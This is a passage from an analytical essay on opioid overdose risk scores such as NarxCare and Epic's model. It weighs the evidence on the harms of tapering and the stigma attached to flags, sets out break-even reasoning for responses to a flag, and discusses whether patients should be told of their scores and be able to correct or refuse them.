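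If stopping did cause the differences in these studies, the amount of harm would still depend heavily on which study is right. Suppose that flags led doctors to stop opioids for 1,000 extra patients. If those patients would otherwise have died at the same rate as the veterans who kept their dose, the ratio of 1.33 would mean about 15 extra deaths in a year. Larochelle and colleagues' figures for abrupt stopping would mean about three extra overdoses or suicide events, though anything from none to seven would fit their data. Randomised trials of tapering are under way, but most are too small to measure deaths. Patients who agree to be randomised may also differ from those who have no say in whether they taper.

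A flag is more likely to leave a patient in more pain than to lead to death, but the evidence on pain is also divided. WIRED describes an earlier study by the economist Angela Kilby, who used insurance claims from 38 states that introduced prescription monitoring at different times. She found that the resulting cuts in prescribing led to more pain among hospital patients, more missed workdays and higher medical spending. A change in state law affects everyone, including patients whose doctors had no worries about them, so this design avoids much of the confounding in the tapering studies. However, Larochelle and colleagues cite a review that found low-quality evidence that tapering reduces pain and improves daily life. Patients who choose to taper, with help, may well do better than those whose supply is reduced because of a policy or a score.

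### Words that stay in the record

A flag can also change how the next clinician sees the patient. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, cite earlier research in which clinicians had more negative attitudes towards a person described as a "substance abuser" than towards one described as having a substance use disorder, and were less likely to offer appropriate treatment. They trained a language model to find such wording in intensive care notes, where "alcohol abuse" and its abbreviations were the most common examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether "high Overdose Risk Score" has the same effect as "substance abuser". Clinicians might be less likely to question the score because it sounds more scientific.

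A note in the chart can also outlast the score that prompted it. A Narx Score covers two years of prescriptions, so it can fall as old ones drop out, but a note that another practice dismissed the patient over a high score can remain after that. Later clinicians may copy it into their own notes, and Sethi and colleagues warn that AI-written notes and summaries could spread biased language further. A program that scans notes for opioid misuse, like the Wisconsin screener, might then use a suspicion that began with one score as evidence for another. Lasting harm by this route is plausible, but there is little evidence on how often labels spread this way.

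Patients also respond to suspicion. Kathryn told WIRED that pharmacists' and doctors' manner changes once they have seen her score, and compared it to "a suspect and a detective". *The Stigma Surrounding Opioid Use as a Barrier to Cancer-Pain Management* (Harsanyi, Cuthbert and Schulte, 2023) describes how stigma can affect people with advanced cancer, for whom opioids are standard care. Many feel ashamed of taking opioids and uncomfortable discussing them with clinicians, and some don't take them as prescribed, which usually leaves their pain undertreated. The review concerns opioid stigma in general. A patient who already feels ashamed and then learns of a risk score has one more reason not to mention pain, drinking or an earlier overdose, and the clinician loses information that isn't in any database.

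### Patients without a flag

Not flagging a patient can also do harm. McElfresh and colleagues warn that too low a score can lead a clinician to miss a chance to prevent misuse or a fatal overdose. The New York Times raises the same concern about AvertD, a genetic test for OUD risk, since a falsely reassuring result could lead to careless prescribing.

Most unflagged patients are at low risk, but it is dangerous for a clinician to drop a precaution because no alert has appeared. Epic's score missed more than nine in ten of the patients who went on to have an overdose or an OUD diagnosis. A doctor who used to discuss naloxone with every patient on a high dose, and now does so only after an alert, could miss most of the people who turn out to need it.

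## Is it justified to flag people for a harm that most of them will never suffer?

Whether a flag is justified depends mostly on what the clinician does next. It is reasonable for a clinic to offer naloxone to hundreds of people to reach one who will need it, but not to take pain medicine away from hundreds for the same purpose.

### The case in four premises

Researchers who build opioid risk tools usually defend them in a few sentences at the start of a paper. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

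- Opioid overdose is a grave harm, and some overdoses are preventable.
- Health records contain information about risk that clinicians miss.
- Clinicians have little time, so they need to know which patients to attend to first.
- A supportive offer costs a wrongly flagged patient very little.

Overdose is a grave harm. Gellad and colleagues put opioid-related deaths in the United States at 54,743 in 2024. *Supporting Patients Prescribed Opioids in the Era of “Fentanyl Free America”* (Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that opioid overdose deaths fell by about half between June 2023 and January 2026, and that synthetic opioids, mainly illegal fentanyl, still account for 85% to 90% of them. The national total therefore overstates the danger to patients who take only what a pharmacy dispenses.

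It is harder to show how many of these deaths are preventable. *Comparing Projected Fatal Overdose Outcomes and Costs of Strategies* (Zang, Bessey and colleagues, 2022) modelled the effect of handing out 10,000 extra naloxone kits a year in Rhode Island. It projected about 25% fewer opioid overdose deaths if the kits went to people who inject drugs in the areas with the greatest need. The projected benefit is large, but it comes from a simulation, and many people who inject drugs have no opioid prescription to include in a risk score.

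A trial in 67 communities in four states found no clear reduction in opioid overdose deaths. Half of the communities received help choosing and carrying out measures against overdose, while the rest waited for it. Physician's Weekly's *Multimodal Intervention Does Not Cut Opioid Overdose Deaths* reports 47.2 deaths per 100,000 people in the first group and 51.7 in the second. The adjusted ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.09, so the true effect could be anything from 24% fewer deaths to 9% more. The Veterans Health Administration's required reviews did not detectably reduce recorded overdoses either. Naloxone reverses overdoses, but there is little evidence so far that acting on a flag prevents them.

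The comparison with Medicare's rules showed that records reveal risks that simple rules miss, but not whether they reveal risks that clinicians miss. A doctor who has known a patient for years has more information than a dose rule uses. Researchers could test this more fairly by asking doctors to name the patients they worry about most, then checking whether the software finds others who come to harm. In the Wisconsin hospital, clinicians ordered 87% of addiction consultations without using the alert.

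The Florida doctors whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much they would learn from a score. One said that seeing the reasons behind a score would be very helpful "if it was something I wasn't looking at". Another, who mostly wrote refills, got no benefit from the clinic's existing alert. Doctors who tested a later version thought it would help most with new or unfamiliar patients, including colleagues' patients. That is plausible but worrying, because the flag would then be most informative about the patients whom doctors find easiest to turn away. Earlier testers had said that the alert would make them think again before prescribing to a new patient.

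A service that doesn't have time to reach every patient has a good reason to rank them. *A Review of Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict Persistent Postoperative Opioid Use* (Gabriel, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that early prediction could direct surgical patients to transitional pain clinics, which manage pain and opioid use after an operation, or to specialised nerve treatments. A hospital can't offer these to every patient.

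A clinic could offer naloxone to nearly everyone. One Florida doctor, who also did medico-legal work, thought that anybody on a long-term opioid should have it. A clinic that followed this advice would not need a score to decide who gets naloxone, and it would also reach the patients the score misses. This weakens an argument for flagging that relies on both scarcity and low cost, because the cheaper and safer a response is, the less reason there is to ration it. Flags are most useful when the response takes a lot of staff time but is unlikely to hurt the patient, such as a long appointment with a pain specialist or an addiction nurse.

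Alerts also use up time themselves, and Epic's score produces about 13 false alarms for each correct one.

Nearly all flagged patients will never suffer the predicted harm, so the case for flagging depends most on the premise that the response burdens them little. Offering naloxone fits that premise. Some patients decline it or never collect it, and a few may find the offer insulting, but it won't leave them in pain. However, a flag doesn't guarantee that doctors will offer naloxone. When Nguyen and colleagues asked three doctors to rank possible responses to a high-risk patient, the doctors put adjusting the opioid dose first, reducing other risky medicines second, referral third and naloxone last. Three doctors are too few to represent a profession, and most of those who tested a reworded alert did order naloxone. Still, the case for flagging assumes that doctors will respond with naloxone,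 which these three ranked last.

### Naloxone, a case review or a refused prescription

An invented example shows how much the response to a flag matters. Suppose a serious overdose counts as 1,000 points of harm. For a patient who would otherwise overdose, offering naloxone prevents an average of only 50 points, because some patients never fill the prescription and others overdose with nobody there to help. For each flagged patient who would not overdose, the offer causes 0.1 points of harm in lost time and embarrassment.

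A patient who would otherwise overdose gains 100 points from either a case review or a refused prescription. The review helps that much because the team can also change medicines and arrange treatment. Everyone else loses 2 points from a review, mostly because the team will occasionally cut a dose that was doing no harm, and 50 points from a refusal, because of months of poorly controlled pain.

A response does more good than harm if the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who would come to harm, is above a break-even point:

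break-even PPV = cost to a wrongly flagged patient ÷ (benefit to a correctly flagged patient + cost to a wrongly flagged patient)

For a case review, the break-even point is 2 ÷ (100 + 2), or about 2%. The table gives the break-even point for each response and the total for 1,000 flagged patients at two PPVs. The higher PPV is close to that of Epic's flag, although Epic's outcome included new diagnoses of opioid use disorder (OUD) as well as overdoses.

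| Response to the flag | Break-even PPV | Points gained or lost at a PPV of 7% | Points gained or lost at a PPV of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer naloxone | 0.2% | +3,407 | +401 |
| Hold a case review | 2% | +5,140 | −980 |
| Refuse the prescription | 33% | −39,500 | −48,500 |

At a PPV of 7%, 70 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise overdose. Reviews benefit those patients by 7,000 points and harm the other 930 by 1,860 points, for a net gain of 5,140. At 1%, only ten patients benefit, and reviews do more harm than good. Naloxone is worth offering at either PPV, and would still produce a small net gain at the PPV of one in 333 that researchers expect from the live Florida alert.

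Different numbers would change the break-even points. If poorly controlled pain counted for only 10 points, refusing would break even at a PPV of 9%, which is still above Epic's 7%. The same would be true of case reviews if they led to so many needless dose cuts that the average harm they caused rose from 2 points to 10.

The example also favors refusal by assuming that it protects the patients who are in danger. If some of them turn to illegal fentanyl, refusal could do more harm than good, and then no PPV would be high enough to justify it. In the British Columbia study, the link between stopping opioids and overdose was strongest in patients with OUD. A refused patient may also struggle to find another doctor, because many clinics turn away new patients who take opioids.

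A health system decides whether to show a flag, but each doctor decides how to respond, so a flag can do harm overall even if it helps in the great majority of cases. Suppose that the PPV is 7%, and that most doctors offer naloxone while the rest refuse the prescription because of the flag. On these figures, the harm outweighs the benefit once about 8% of flagged patients are refused. At a PPV of 1%, the threshold is below 1%.

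Nguyen and colleagues sensibly advise developers to consider the type of intervention and its possible unintended consequences when they set a threshold. But a threshold controls only who gets a flag. To keep refusals rare, a health system also has to shape the response to the flag, for example with an alert that offers naloxone and doesn't mention the opioid order. If it can't, it probably should not show the flag at all, judging by the invented figures.

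### Judging people by what similar patients did

The points total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. At a PPV of 7%, 930 of every 1,000 patients flagged are burdened so that the other 70 can benefit. The 930 are flagged because their records resemble those of people who came to harm. Many people would call this unfair even if the total were positive, because they think a patient who has taken every tablet as prescribed deserves a decision based on that.

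Daniel Wolfe argues in the Rockefeller Foundation's article that a score should not replace the conversation between doctor and patient, and that the algorithm purports to determine what is best for patients "without their input". Buonora and colleagues, a group of clinicians and researchers in chronic pain, addiction medicine and bioethics, object that such models predict from past patterns without identifying what caused them. If poor access to care produced a pattern, the model will treat the effects of that poor access as signs of risk in the patient.

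The usual defense is that medicine routinely acts on statistical risk. Doctors prescribe statins to people who have never had a heart attack because people of similar age, blood pressure and cholesterol have heart attacks more often. Most of these patients would not have had one even without the drug, yet few people think their doctors wronged them by prescribing it.

The comparison with statins is a good reply to anyone who objects to every use of group statistics, but it has limits. A statin is an extra treatment that the patient can decline, and the patient who bears the side effects is also the one who might benefit. A high opioid score can lead to less treatment, and it can make a doctor doubt what the patient says, which high cholesterol doesn't do. The comparison therefore supports using a score to offer naloxone, but not to refuse oxycodone. A closer comparison for that refusal would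 be a doctor who withheld a painkiller because other people with the same cholesterol had misused it.

Opioid harm is also rarer than heart disease, which makes individual predictions less reliable. The economist Angela Kilby, quoted on Northeastern University's news site, said that identifying one person's baseline risk of opioid use disorder is "sort of like trying to find a needle in a haystack".

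Another reply is that doctors judge patients by their resemblance to other patients, with or without software. A doctor's hunch about a new patient draws on earlier patients who looked or talked the same way. Beverly Schechtman lost pain relief because a doctor drew conclusions from her history of childhood abuse, without a computed score.

Psychiatric staff who use formal tools to predict violence have made similar points. In *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, a study of services for people with early psychosis, many clinicians felt that a formal tool made no difference to stigma because the usual unstructured assessment also sorts people by risk. In *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, four staff members and two developers interviewed in Sweden thought that asking everyone the same questions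 made assessments more uniform and therefore fairer, but they feared that colleagues would misread the results and label some patients as inherently dangerous.

Both studies report the views of staff, who don't have to live with the label, so they are weak evidence that patients lose nothing. They do show that staff would still judge patients by their resemblance to others if the score were removed. But a doctor with a hunch can ask why the patient saw four surgeons in a year and change their mind, whereas even a good explanation doesn't change a score until the records change. A flag is therefore much easier to defend if it prompts the doctor to ask the patient for an explanation than if it is used instead of asking.

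### Public criteria and an examiner

A clinician who diagnoses OUD applies 11 published criteria to a patient in the room. The patient can dispute the clinician's finding on any criterion, and a second clinician can repeat the examination. Someone who gets a high Overdose Risk Score has neither safeguard. Bamboo Health shares the score's weights with its clients but not with the public, and nobody examines the patient before the score appears. According to KFF Health News, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has warned that scores from "proprietary algorithms that are not publicly available" could produce biased results.

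Buonora and colleagues do not object to prediction itself. They contrast NarxCare with two older tools whose developers published and tested them openly. The Canadian CT head rule helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a minor head injury, and the TIMI risk score estimates the danger to patients with certain heart problems. A doctor can check every item in either tool. Buonora and colleagues argue that NarxCare lacks the evidence to justify nationwide use, and they question how much of a clinical decision doctors should hand to a tool they can't inspect.

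STORM's developers have published its weights, so scoring does not require secrecy, and companies that keep their weights secret could publish them at any time. Publication would not ensure that anyone examines the scores, however, and it might not change what doctors do. A full explanation of a score can give a doctor better reasons to help a patient or more reasons to refuse. One of the Florida doctors thought that the list of predictors could come up when explaining "why I am not prescribing for them". Another pointed out that many predictors can't be changed, so they would not help to make a patient safer.

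The more serious problem is that clinicians may act on a flag without examining the patient or the records. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, a review of these tools, describes the appeal of summing up a long history in one number, but warns that this can remove context and lead clinicians to react to a label instead of reviewing the data. A health system can reduce this danger by requiring someone to review the patient's records, and preferably see the patient, before anyone acts on a flag. The Veterans Health Administration's case reviews do roughly this, but they take more staff time than many clinics can spare.

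Clinicians also need to know their legal position if they disagree with the score. In *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, Amer and colleagues (2025) ask what the legal consequences are if a clinician overrides an algorithm for ethical reasons. They also expect some outputs to be wrong, and say it remains unclear who is responsible for dealing with those errors. Until that is clear, a company can call its score advisory while doctors treat it as an instruction.

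### Care or control?

Authorities can also use tools that flag patients in danger to find doctors who prescribe a lot. Jennifer Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that the platforms built on prescription databases were designed for and funded by law enforcement agencies, and that these agencies search the data for prescribers to investigate. Buonora and colleagues report that state and federal justice departments helped fund NarxCare's rapid spread, and fear that clinicians worried about prosecution will follow a score against their own judgement.

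Amer and colleagues describe how clinicians who treat OUD are supposed to put the patient first but also regulate the patient's behaviour, and how these two roles can conflict. A flag doesn't indicate which role the clinician should take. A doctor in the caring role will ask about pain and offer naloxone, while one in the regulating role will look for evidence of misuse.

Institutions may want the score for their own reasons. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* uses internal company documents to argue that the opioid industry promoted tools like NarxCare as proof that it was managing the crisis. On this account, the tools direct attention to patients' behaviour and away from the industry's aggressive marketing. A hospital could similarly use a flag to show that it took precautions, whether or not they helped anyone.

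Money meant for treatment can also pay for surveillance. In *Are Opioid Settlement Funds Underwriting the US Surveillance State?*, Saucier, Lohman and Malinowska (2026) describe how states and localities are spending the nearly $60 billion due from companies accused of causing the overdose crisis. Much of it funds treatment and other services, but a growing number of places spend some of it on police technology such as Flock surveillance cameras. Saucier and colleagues argue that spending on enforcement can drive people who use drugs away from the services the money should support. Their argument is about policing rather than risk scores, but a patient who expects the police to see a clinic's data has the same reason to avoid the clinic.

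A score could still help patients. Clinicians can find a dangerous combination of drugs in a database even if police departments paid for it. According to the review of prescribing tools, building prescription databases into health records makes clinicians check them more often and can reduce overlapping prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines. This benefits patients, though the benefit may come from the prescription list rather than the score.

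Fear of liability doesn't always lead doctors to refuse opioids either. The Florida doctor who did medico-legal work cited the current legal climate as a reason to prescribe more naloxone. But a doctor with the same fear could refuse to prescribe the opioid instead. A health system that wants doctors to choose naloxone could promise to use the scores only for care, keep them out of disciplinary cases, and count refusals as carefully as overdoses.

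The debate continues. *Ethics of Surveillance in the Public Health Response to the Opioid Crisis* (Congdon, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November, discusses patient privacy, health equity and prescription monitoring.

### Predicting where overdoses will happen

Some researchers would prefer to make predictions about places rather than individual patients. Nicole Fitzgerald, who studies emerging drug trends at Columbia University, told Filter that the most promising uses of prediction are at the level of populations and the drug supply. Her example was wastewater testing, which measures drug use in an area without identifying anyone. A false wastewater alarm may lead a public health team to hand out naloxone that nobody needed, whereas a patient with a mistaken flag in their record may face stigma or lose pain treatment.

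The best-developed American example is PROVIDENT, a Rhode Island project that forecasts overdose deaths in each of the state's 809 populated census block groups (small neighbourhoods). *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention* (Skinner, Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 20% of neighbourhoods with the highest forecasts consistently contain more than 40% of the overdose deaths in the next six months. According to a related study, *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, the project contracted with outreach organisations to use the forecasts when deciding where to distribute naloxone and send street teams.

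These forecasts are much less precise than a patient's flag. If the neighbourhoods have similar populations, people in the chosen ones die of overdoses at about twice the average rate, while patients flagged by Epic's model had about 21 times the average risk of the outcome it predicts. The lower precision matters less than it would in a clinic, because a wrongly chosen neighbourhood just gets some extra naloxone. The forecasts also cover people who buy fentanyl and never see a doctor, who would be missed by a score based on prescriptions.

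It is less clear that forecasts change what outreach workers do. A trial randomly divided Rhode Island's 39 municipalities, and its online map showed forecasts for only some of them. In the first seven months, staff clicked on 92% of the high-risk neighbourhoods where the map showed the forecast and 52% of those where it was hidden. By the first half of 2024, the figures were 32% and 33%. Clicks also don't show whether anyone delivered naloxone, and only 36 people used the map. The trial was designed to test whether the forecasts reduce overdoses, and the team discussed its findings in NDARC's April webinar, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026).

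The main limitation of a neighbourhood forecast is that it can't direct care to a particular person. An outreach team can use it to decide where to park a van, but a doctor can't use it to find out that a patient takes oxycodone with a benzodiazepine and has been in hospital twice this year. It also doesn't help high-risk patients in neighbourhoods with few overdoses, and up to 60% of Rhode Island's overdose deaths happen outside the chosen areas.

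Allen and Cerdá (2022), in *Opportunities for opioid overdose prediction*, argue for more prediction at the population level without rejecting predictions about individuals. They praise a model that estimates the three-month overdose risk of people insured through Medicaid, and think it could help clinicians offer naloxone and medication for opioid use disorder and refer patients to social services. They also warn that many parts of the United States increasingly treat overdose as a crime, so an algorithm meant to guide care could expose people to further harm. Maps of predicted overdoses carry the same danger, because police could use them to choose where to patrol, and everyone who lives there would come under extra scrutiny.

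The two kinds of prediction suit different responses. Health systems can offer naloxone to whole neighbourhoods, and to everyone on long-term opioids, without singling out patients. Flagging a person makes more sense for care that depends on that person's history, such as making a risky combination of medicines safer or starting buprenorphine, provided the clinic has staff available to do it.

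## Should patients be told of a flag, and be able to refuse or correct it?

A clinician should tell a patient about a flag before using it to cut or refuse treatment, and patients should be able to get wrong entries corrected quickly. Neither happens reliably in the United States. Patients have a weaker case for opting out altogether, because a doctor who can't see someone's other prescriptions may add a dangerous one.

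A patient could claim a right to know that a score exists, to have it explained, to correct the data behind it, or to opt out. These claims need separate answers. The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi has made the most developed argument that patients are wronged when they can't dispute a score.

### Pozzi's argument

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, for example by disbelieving them for a bad reason. Miranda Fricker set out the idea in a 2007 book and described two kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than they should, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he thinks women exaggerate. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack shared concepts that would help them understand or describe what is happening to them. Before doctors recognised postpartum depression, a woman who had it might have concluded that she was a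 bad mother.

Pozzi argues that NarxCare causes both. The argument about testimony, which Pozzi (2023) makes in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests often can't confirm chronic pain, so a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an opioid has to judge whether the patient is believable.
2. Doctors use the risk score to make that judgement.
3. The score is a poor guide to it, because it relies on patterns across many people that may not fit this patient.
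4. A doctor who disbelieves a patient because of the score is therefore doing so for a bad reason.
5. One fair-minded doctor can't put this right, because other doctors and pharmacists see the same score and none of them can change it. Pozzi calls this a "contestability vacuum".

Pozzi accepts that doctors can discount what a patient says when they have good reason to think the patient is lying.

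A companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023), makes the argument about concepts. Doctors have agreed criteria for opioid use disorder (OUD), but a high score can bring the same suspicion on a patient who meets none of them. Pozzi calls this "automated hermeneutical appropriation", meaning that software sets the meaning of a concept without human oversight. Pozzi's main example is Kathryn, the Michigan student whose dogs' prescriptions may have raised her scores. She worked out a likely explanation but found no way to clear her record.

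Some of Pozzi's evidence is weaker than it looks. To show that scores affect doctors' trust, Pozzi quotes interviews published in 2014 and 2016. One doctor called checking the database "a cat and mouse thing" and kept the checks secret from patients where possible. Another would leave the room to fetch the report, then confront a patient who seemed to be lying. Both were talking about prescription reports, so the interviews don't show what effect a score has beyond that of the report. Pozzi also relies on Jennifer Oliva's list of inputs, which includes criminal history and sexual trauma, though NarxCare probably uses neither. The opioid score is also less opaque than Pozzi suggests, since the company has published the arithmetic behind it.

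The third step is justified even without any of this. About 93% of the patients Epic's score flagged had no recorded overdose or OUD diagnosis in the following year, so a doctor who took the flag as proof that a patient was hiding a problem would usually be wrong.

### Does the fault lie with the software or with doctors?

Doctors disbelieved patients for bad reasons long before they had risk scores. Burns, in *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, argues that software could reduce the problem, because outsiders can inspect a well-made model and correct its biases but have no way to check what a doctor's biases were on a particular day. Burns concedes that current opioid scores may not be this rigorous, so the argument mostly applies to tools that somebody could build.

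Another commentator, Gillett, objected that Pozzi idealises ordinary medical practice. Pozzi agreed that ordinary practice is full of epistemic injustice but argued that scores spread it further, because a colleague can overrule one biased doctor but would see the same misleading score. This is a real difference, though a doctor's written suspicions can also follow a patient from clinic to clinic.

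A further commentary blamed automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. If that is the main fault, doctors need better training more than different software. Pozzi's short summary for a BMJ blog, *How much credibility does my testimony deserve* (2023), had put automation bias first among the reasons. But Pozzi doubts that training would be enough, because doctors are "legally required to observe PDMP recommendations".

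States often require doctors to check the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), which is different from requiring them to follow a risk score. Bobby Mukkamala, a Michigan surgeon, looked into a patient's raised score and found no cause for concern. Still, a doctor who is afraid of losing their licence may follow a score without trusting it, and training in the score's limits won't remove that fear.

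*Privilege Under Review* (Hummel, 2026) replies most closely to the charge of testimonial injustice. Hummel notes that Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and a doctor can trust a computer too much without being prejudiced against anyone. Hummel adds that setting aside a patient's account isn't unjust if the tool really is the better guide, and that a health system might even accept some epistemic injustice in exchange for much better care. Hummel still accepts the charge against NarxCare because of its accuracy problems, and cites Cochran and colleagues' finding that people with falsely high scores had more pain and disability.

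That study can't settle whether patients are more reliable than the score, because Cochran and colleagues judged the score against an interview in which people described their own drug use, and so treated the patients' accounts as correct. A fair test would compare both with something independent, such as drug tests or later overdoses. Until someone does this, the charge of epistemic injustice is plausible but unproven. Patients have a reasonable complaint even without that proof, because they can't answer evidence they have never seen.

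### The claim to know

Kathryn could explain the vets' prescriptions only because she found out about her scores. A patient who doesn't know about a flag can't offer an explanation, and may not realise that one is needed.

Patients currently have more access to their prescription records than to their risk scores. Oregon PDMP's *Patient rights* promises patients a free copy of their record and the names of those who have looked at it. Elsewhere, according to Bamboo Health, access to the report depends on the state. Patients who have never heard of risk scores have little reason to ask. Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, an information sheet for patients, gives the good but non-binding advice that clinicians should always discuss any concerns with the patient before changing treatment.

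The strongest objection to telling patients about a flag is that it may frighten them away from care. In 2019, researchers interviewed 39 people, individually or in focus groups, about a Massachusetts data warehouse that links health and other state records to study opioid harm. Participants worried that someone could use such data to deny insurance, threaten parental rights or prosecute people. Participants who were researchers, many of whom also treated patients, expected these fears to keep some people from seeking care, even if the harms were unlikely. But participants also thought that collecting data without people's knowledge creates mistrust, and they wanted people with opioid use disorder and their families involved in decisions about how the data are used.

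This evidence about flags is indirect. The warehouse gives researchers anonymised data and does not alert patients' doctors. The 39 participants were researchers, people who manage or control access to data, and patient advocates, many of them recruited through support networks for families. They could say how they expected patients to feel, but the study did not include a sample of patients.

Patients were fairly positive in the CTN-0095 trial of Opioid Wizard, a tool that produced printouts for them. In *Patient impressions of opioid-related printouts, discussions and care*, Rossom, Haapala and colleagues (2026) surveyed 277 patients during the tool's first seven to nine months. Of these, 88% thought primary care was the right place to discuss opioid risks. Half had discussed opioids at their visit, and 84% of those patients felt the conversation was sensitive.

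Only 22% of the patients, or about 61 people, remembered seeing a printout. Of those, 85% said it made them more comfortable discussing opioid risk. So disclosure can go well, but a printout often fails to inform the patient. The survey also can't rule out that disclosure drives people away, because anyone who had stopped coming to the clinic was probably less likely to answer. Patients who approve of discussing opioids in primary care also may not approve of a hidden score.

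Earlier interviews with 20 patients, reported in *Patient perspectives on opioid risk discussions in primary care* (Hooker, Essien and colleagues, 2022), found that handouts were more acceptable if they seemed to come from the clinician's own assessment and not from a computer. This gives clinics an incentive to hide the computer's role, but it would be more honest for the clinician to review the record first, then tell the patient both that software flagged a concern and what the clinician thinks of it.

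The clinician can also explain that most flags are false alarms. Some patients may still be frightened, but Kathryn found out in a far worse way, from a letter ending her care because of a NarxCare report.

### The claim to an explanation

An explanation lets a patient point out what the software can't take into account. For example, if a clinician went over the prescribers counted in the sample patient's score of 632, the patient might reply that all of them were treating the same broken leg.

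The main objection is that even an accurate explanation may not help the patient. A veteran might learn that a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder raised his STORM estimate. He can't remove the diagnosis, and he may decide to tell his doctors less in future. He might also mistake the listed risk factors for causes and stop taking a useful medicine that is among them.

These are good reasons to explain a score in conversation instead of just printing out the factors, but they do little to justify keeping the score secret. An explanation is useful mainly for finding mistakes and misunderstandings, which doesn't require patients to change anything about themselves.

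The explanation a patient gets for a flag depends on the tool and the clinician. Patients can look up the formula for NarxCare's opioid score but not the weights in its Overdose Risk Score. They learn what raised their STORM estimate only if the clinician decides to tell them.

### The claim to correct wrong data

Almost everyone would agree that a false entry in a patient's record should be corrected, but correcting it can be slow. Suppose a woman in Oregon has knee surgery and collects 30 oxycodone tablets of 5 milligrams, enough for five days, but the pharmacy enters 300 by mistake. Her record now shows 450 morphine milligram equivalents a day instead of 45. The recorded total of 2,250 is more than NarxCare's sample patient received from six prescribers in 60 days.

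The first delay comes before anyone knows about the mistake. Her next doctor sees the record and says only that he isn't comfortable prescribing. She has no reason to suspect an error unless he mentions the 300 tablets, in which case she can request her record and see the entry.

Bamboo Health tells patients that a physician cannot correct a NarxCare score and that they should contact the state program for corrections. According to Oregon PDMP's *Patient Prescription Correction Request*, the pharmacy, not the state, has to correct the entry in its own system and send a new record. The woman fills in the form and an authorisation, and the state program contacts the pharmacy for her.

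The correction can stall again at the pharmacy. ComputerTalk's *Prescription monitoring programs*, an article for the pharmacy trade, warns that a pharmacy may correct its own record without completing the correction in the state database. Staff would then see 30 tablets on their screen and tell the woman they had solved the problem, while every doctor who checked the database still saw 300.

Some states set deadlines, but these can leave gaps:

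- The Illinois Administrative Code's *Error Reporting* rule gives a pharmacy seven days to withdraw and resend a wrong entry. The seven days start when the pharmacy notices the error, so a pharmacy that hasn't looked into a complaint may not have started the clock.
- Minnesota PMP's *Error Free Prescriptions* requires pharmacies to resolve errors within seven days of first sending the record, and warns that the state may refer those that don't to investigators. It notifies pharmacies through automatic error reports, which would probably miss a false but plausible number of tablets.
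- New Jersey's rule, N.J. Admin. Code § 13:45A-35.12, requires pharmacies to have written procedures for patients' requests. The patient has to explain the error in writing, state the exact change and document the correct information.

A score calculated from the corrected record should be lower. But the doctor who refused her may never check the record again, and his note stays in her chart. In Oregon she can at least find out who viewed the record and contact them herself. A better system would mark an entry as disputed while the pharmacy checks it, then notify everyone who had seen the wrong version.

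Other errors arise outside the pharmacy. A brochure from the Alabama Department of Public Health (2022) describes "Patients Incorrectly Linked Together", where the database merges two people's records. Each pharmacy may have entered its prescription correctly, so asking the pharmacy for a correction won't help. The Texas Medical Association's *Mismatch Game* describes doctors who look up the wrong person, which can make an innocent patient look like a drug abuser. It also describes doctors who search for "Bill" and miss the prescriptions under "William", which can hide a real danger.

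If the vets prescribed the drugs and the pharmacies recorded them under Kathryn's name, as the rules require, there was no false entry to correct. She needed a way to add an explanation that later doctors would see, or software that left animals' prescriptions out of her score.

The strongest objection to letting patients control their data is that some would ask to remove accurate information. One researcher in the Massachusetts study recalled a patient who wanted his sexual orientation deleted from his medical record, although the researcher used it to guide the patient's care. A patient might likewise dispute a real benzodiazepine prescription that makes an opioid dangerous. Someone therefore has to check the request against the original prescription, but that shouldn't take long.

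### The claim to opt out

A patient might want to opt out of the database, the score, or whatever the clinician proposes because of the score. The last kind of refusal is the easiest to accept. A patient can decline naloxone or a referral, and a clinic shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence of addiction.

Patients generally can't keep their prescriptions out of the database, because the law requires pharmacies to report them. This helps protect patients, since a doctor who doesn't know that a patient takes sedatives may prescribe an opioid that stops the patient's breathing. If patients could opt out, those with the most to hide would be among the most likely to do so, as would some of those in the most danger.

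The case for letting patients refuse the score is stronger, since the doctor would still see the list of prescriptions. People in the Massachusetts study distinguished commercial uses of data from public health monitoring. One data manager favoured an opt-out for commercial uses but thought the government could legitimately compel participation in public health monitoring. NarxCare is a bit of both, because a private company calculates its scores from records that patients can't withhold.

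But an opt-out might not protect the patients who use it. If people with high scores were the most likely to refuse, doctors would soon treat a missing score as a warning. A health system that doubts a score's value could avoid this by hiding it for all patients. Organisations that receive Narx Scores can already choose whether to display them in their own record systems, according to NarxCare's online guide, but patients can't.

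### Medicare's notices and appeals

Medicare gives patients much better protection when one of its private drug plans tries to restrict their access to opioids. The plans must run drug management programs, which look for members who have had an opioid overdose or who show risky patterns such as high doses from several prescribers. A plan can then limit a member to particular prescribers or pharmacies for opioids and benzodiazepines. People who have cancer-related pain or sickle cell disease or are in hospice care are exempt.

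The plan must first review the case and try to contact the prescribers. It then writes to the member, explains the proposed limit, and invites the member to send information and name preferred prescribers or pharmacies. It generally must wait at least 30 days before sending a second letter that imposes the limit and explains how to appeal. If the plan rejects the appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A limit lasts up to a year, and the plan can extend it for one more.

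| | Medicare plan limits a member's prescribers or pharmacies | Doctor refuses a prescription because of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice beforehand | Required | Usually none |
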